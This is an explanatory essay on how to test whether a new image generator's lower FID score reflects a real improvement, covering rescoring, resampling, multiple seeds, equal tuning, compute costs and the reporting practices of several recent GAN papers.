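Suppose a new GAN has an FID of 2.40 and its baseline has 2.50, a score copied from an earlier paper. Each score comes from one training run. The following checks are listed in order of increasing effort.

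1. Rescore both with the same code. This requires only the baseline's released network or images. If the lead disappears, it came from the scoring, and the team has no evidence that its GAN is better. If it survives, the two scores are at least comparable.
2. Vary the samples, both by generating fresh sets and by changing their size. If the lead survives, the team can claim that this trained network has a lower FID than the other one. If it doesn't, the ranking of the two networks is undecided.
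3. Change the features. The team should use scoring networks that neither GAN relied on in training, and add precision and recall. If the results agree, the team can claim that its network does better on several measures. If they disagree, it can claim only a lower FID, and people need to judge the images.
4. Retrain both with several seeds. If the lead survives, the new recipe beats the old one on this dataset with these settings. If it falls within the noise, the comparison is undecided, which doesn't mean that the two recipes are equally good.
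5. Tune both equally. If the lead survives, the new method is better at that budget. If it disappears, better settings explain the gain, and the team can recommend those settings but not the method.

In the second check, the new GAN's lead of 0.1 (2.40 against 2.50) is large compared with chance variation. If scores vary by 0.4% between sets of images, as they did for the flow model SiT, the lead is about seven standard deviations of the difference. The lead could still come from the bias caused by using a finite number of images. Suppose that with 25,000 images instead of 50,000, the new GAN scores 2.70 and the baseline 3.00. Extrapolating to unlimited images gives 2 × 2.40 − 2.70 = 2.10 for the new GAN and 2 × 2.50 − 3.00 = 2.00 for the baseline, so the baseline is ahead.

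The fourth check is harder to pass. Suppose three runs of the new GAN score 2.40, 2.46 and 2.52, and three runs of the baseline score 2.44, 2.50 and 2.53. The averages are 2.46 and 2.49, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.04. The lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.03, which is less than one standard error. With a spread of 4% between runs, even a true lead of 0.10 would take about eight runs of each model to reach two standard errors.

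*ORCA* (2026), a paper on text-to-image diffusion, shows how to do part of the second check with little computation. The team lacked the resources to retrain each model with several seeds, so they resampled the features of 30,000 existing images 100 times with replacement and recomputed FID each time. As the paper says, the result measures sampling-level uncertainty, so it can't replace the fourth check.

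### Can researchers afford this?

Many teams think they can't report error bars. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) omits them, explaining in an attached checklist that "Error bar is too expensive and is highly uncommon for our community."

Repeating runs and tuning settings can take a lot of compute. One ORCA training run takes one to two days on four GPUs. At that rate, five runs each of two methods would take 40 to 80 GPU-days, and trying 100 settings for each method would take 800 to 1,600 GPU-days.

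Shorter runs can reduce the compute needed to estimate the spread. For SiT, the spread was already about 1–2% of the mean FID after 200,000 training steps. Ten runs of that length take about as much compute as one run of 2 million steps and could give a rough estimate. With GANs, however, short runs would miss late collapses like BigGAN's.

Estimating the noise from a small model is riskier. After 2 million steps, the spread was 0.74% for the smallest SiT and 1.72% for the second largest, so relying on the smallest could underestimate the larger model's noise by more than half. Still, running four seeds of the smallest model, as the GAT team did, is much better than assuming no variation.

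If a team lacks the resources for even this, it can do the first three checks and claim a better network instead of a better method. This smaller claim is enough for readers who only want to use the released model.

Another objection is that a new protocol breaks the historical series, because older models have no scores under it. Teams can report the traditional FID beside the new measures and rescore old models whose networks or images are public, though the rest will have only the old score. But the existing series is less continuous than it looks, since iMF's scores of 1.70 and 3.85 are both called FID on ImageNet.

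The evidence is stronger for the objection that a shared protocol can become a target. The FD-Loss method from *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* improves both FID and the score averaged over six networks. It uses only statistics computed once in advance from real images, not the images themselves. A shared benchmark would probably publish those same statistics so that everyone could compute the score.

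Teams should therefore disclose every network they used for training, tuning or choosing a checkpoint, and test with networks they didn't use for any of these. Gao and colleagues, for example, measured their models with three networks they hadn't used in training. Testing this way is only a partial defence, because once a test network is well known, later teams can train on it too.

Researchers can also manipulate error bars. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show how much a few extra seeds can improve a result. A team could train 20 times and publish the best three runs as its "several seeds". Reporting the total number of runs would make this harder to do without lying.

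### What recent GAN papers report

The table covers two GAN papers from 2026 and the BOLT-GAN paper, revised in October 2026. KID is another distance between Inception features.

| Item | Self-Distilling GAN | EmbeddGAN | BOLT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images for FID | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 for most scores, 50,000 for some |
| Scoring code | Official code of each baseline | clean-fid | pytorch-fid |
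| Other measures | Precision, recall and a distance with untrained networks | Recall | Precision and recall, plus KID and Inception Score on CIFAR-10 |
| Baselines | Rerun, with published scores beside them | Rerun with shared networks | Rerun, mostly with shared networks and settings |
| Main FID scores | No spread between training runs | No spread between training runs | No spread between training runs |
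| Repeated training | Three runs in one ablation | Not shown | Three seeds in some CIFAR-10 experiments |

All three teams reran their baselines, which is better than copying scores, and looked at more than FID. The main gap in their reporting is how much scores vary between training runs, so readers can't tell which of the smaller differences would remain after retraining.

Nowinowski and Krawiec partly make up for this by testing nine settings on faces. FID ranged from 2.74 to 3.57, so even the worst setting beat the baseline's 3.90. In their main table, they report the default setting's 3.15 rather than the best result. The test is good evidence that the gain isn't due to one lucky run, although the baseline's settings were not searched in the same way.

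The missing repeats matter more for Caldwell and colleagues' results. They varied how many outputs EmbeddGAN's embedding network had and got FIDs of 29.25 with ten outputs, 39.18 with 50 and 32.09 with 100. They suggest that too many outputs may dilute the training signal, but that doesn't explain why 100 did better than 50. Chance variation between runs could explain it, and running a few more seeds would help to check.

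Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues treat a small gap in scores as inconclusive. When they varied the balance of real and generated images in training, their default setting had an FID of 36.6 ± 0.8 over three seeds, and another setting had a slightly better FID of 36.2 ± 0.7. They point out that the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the variation between runs, and they keep the default.

For CAT, Hyun and colleagues report the number of generated images, the reference set, the batch size, the training length and the operations per image, which would help another team repeat the measurement. But the main table compares CAT's scores with scores from other papers.

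Hashim and colleagues compare IGAN with other models on four measures, but two of them, SSIM and PSNR, normally measure how closely a picture matches an original, which an image generated from random numbers doesn't have. Their conclusion also leaves out that the ImageNet scores cover only 20 classes.
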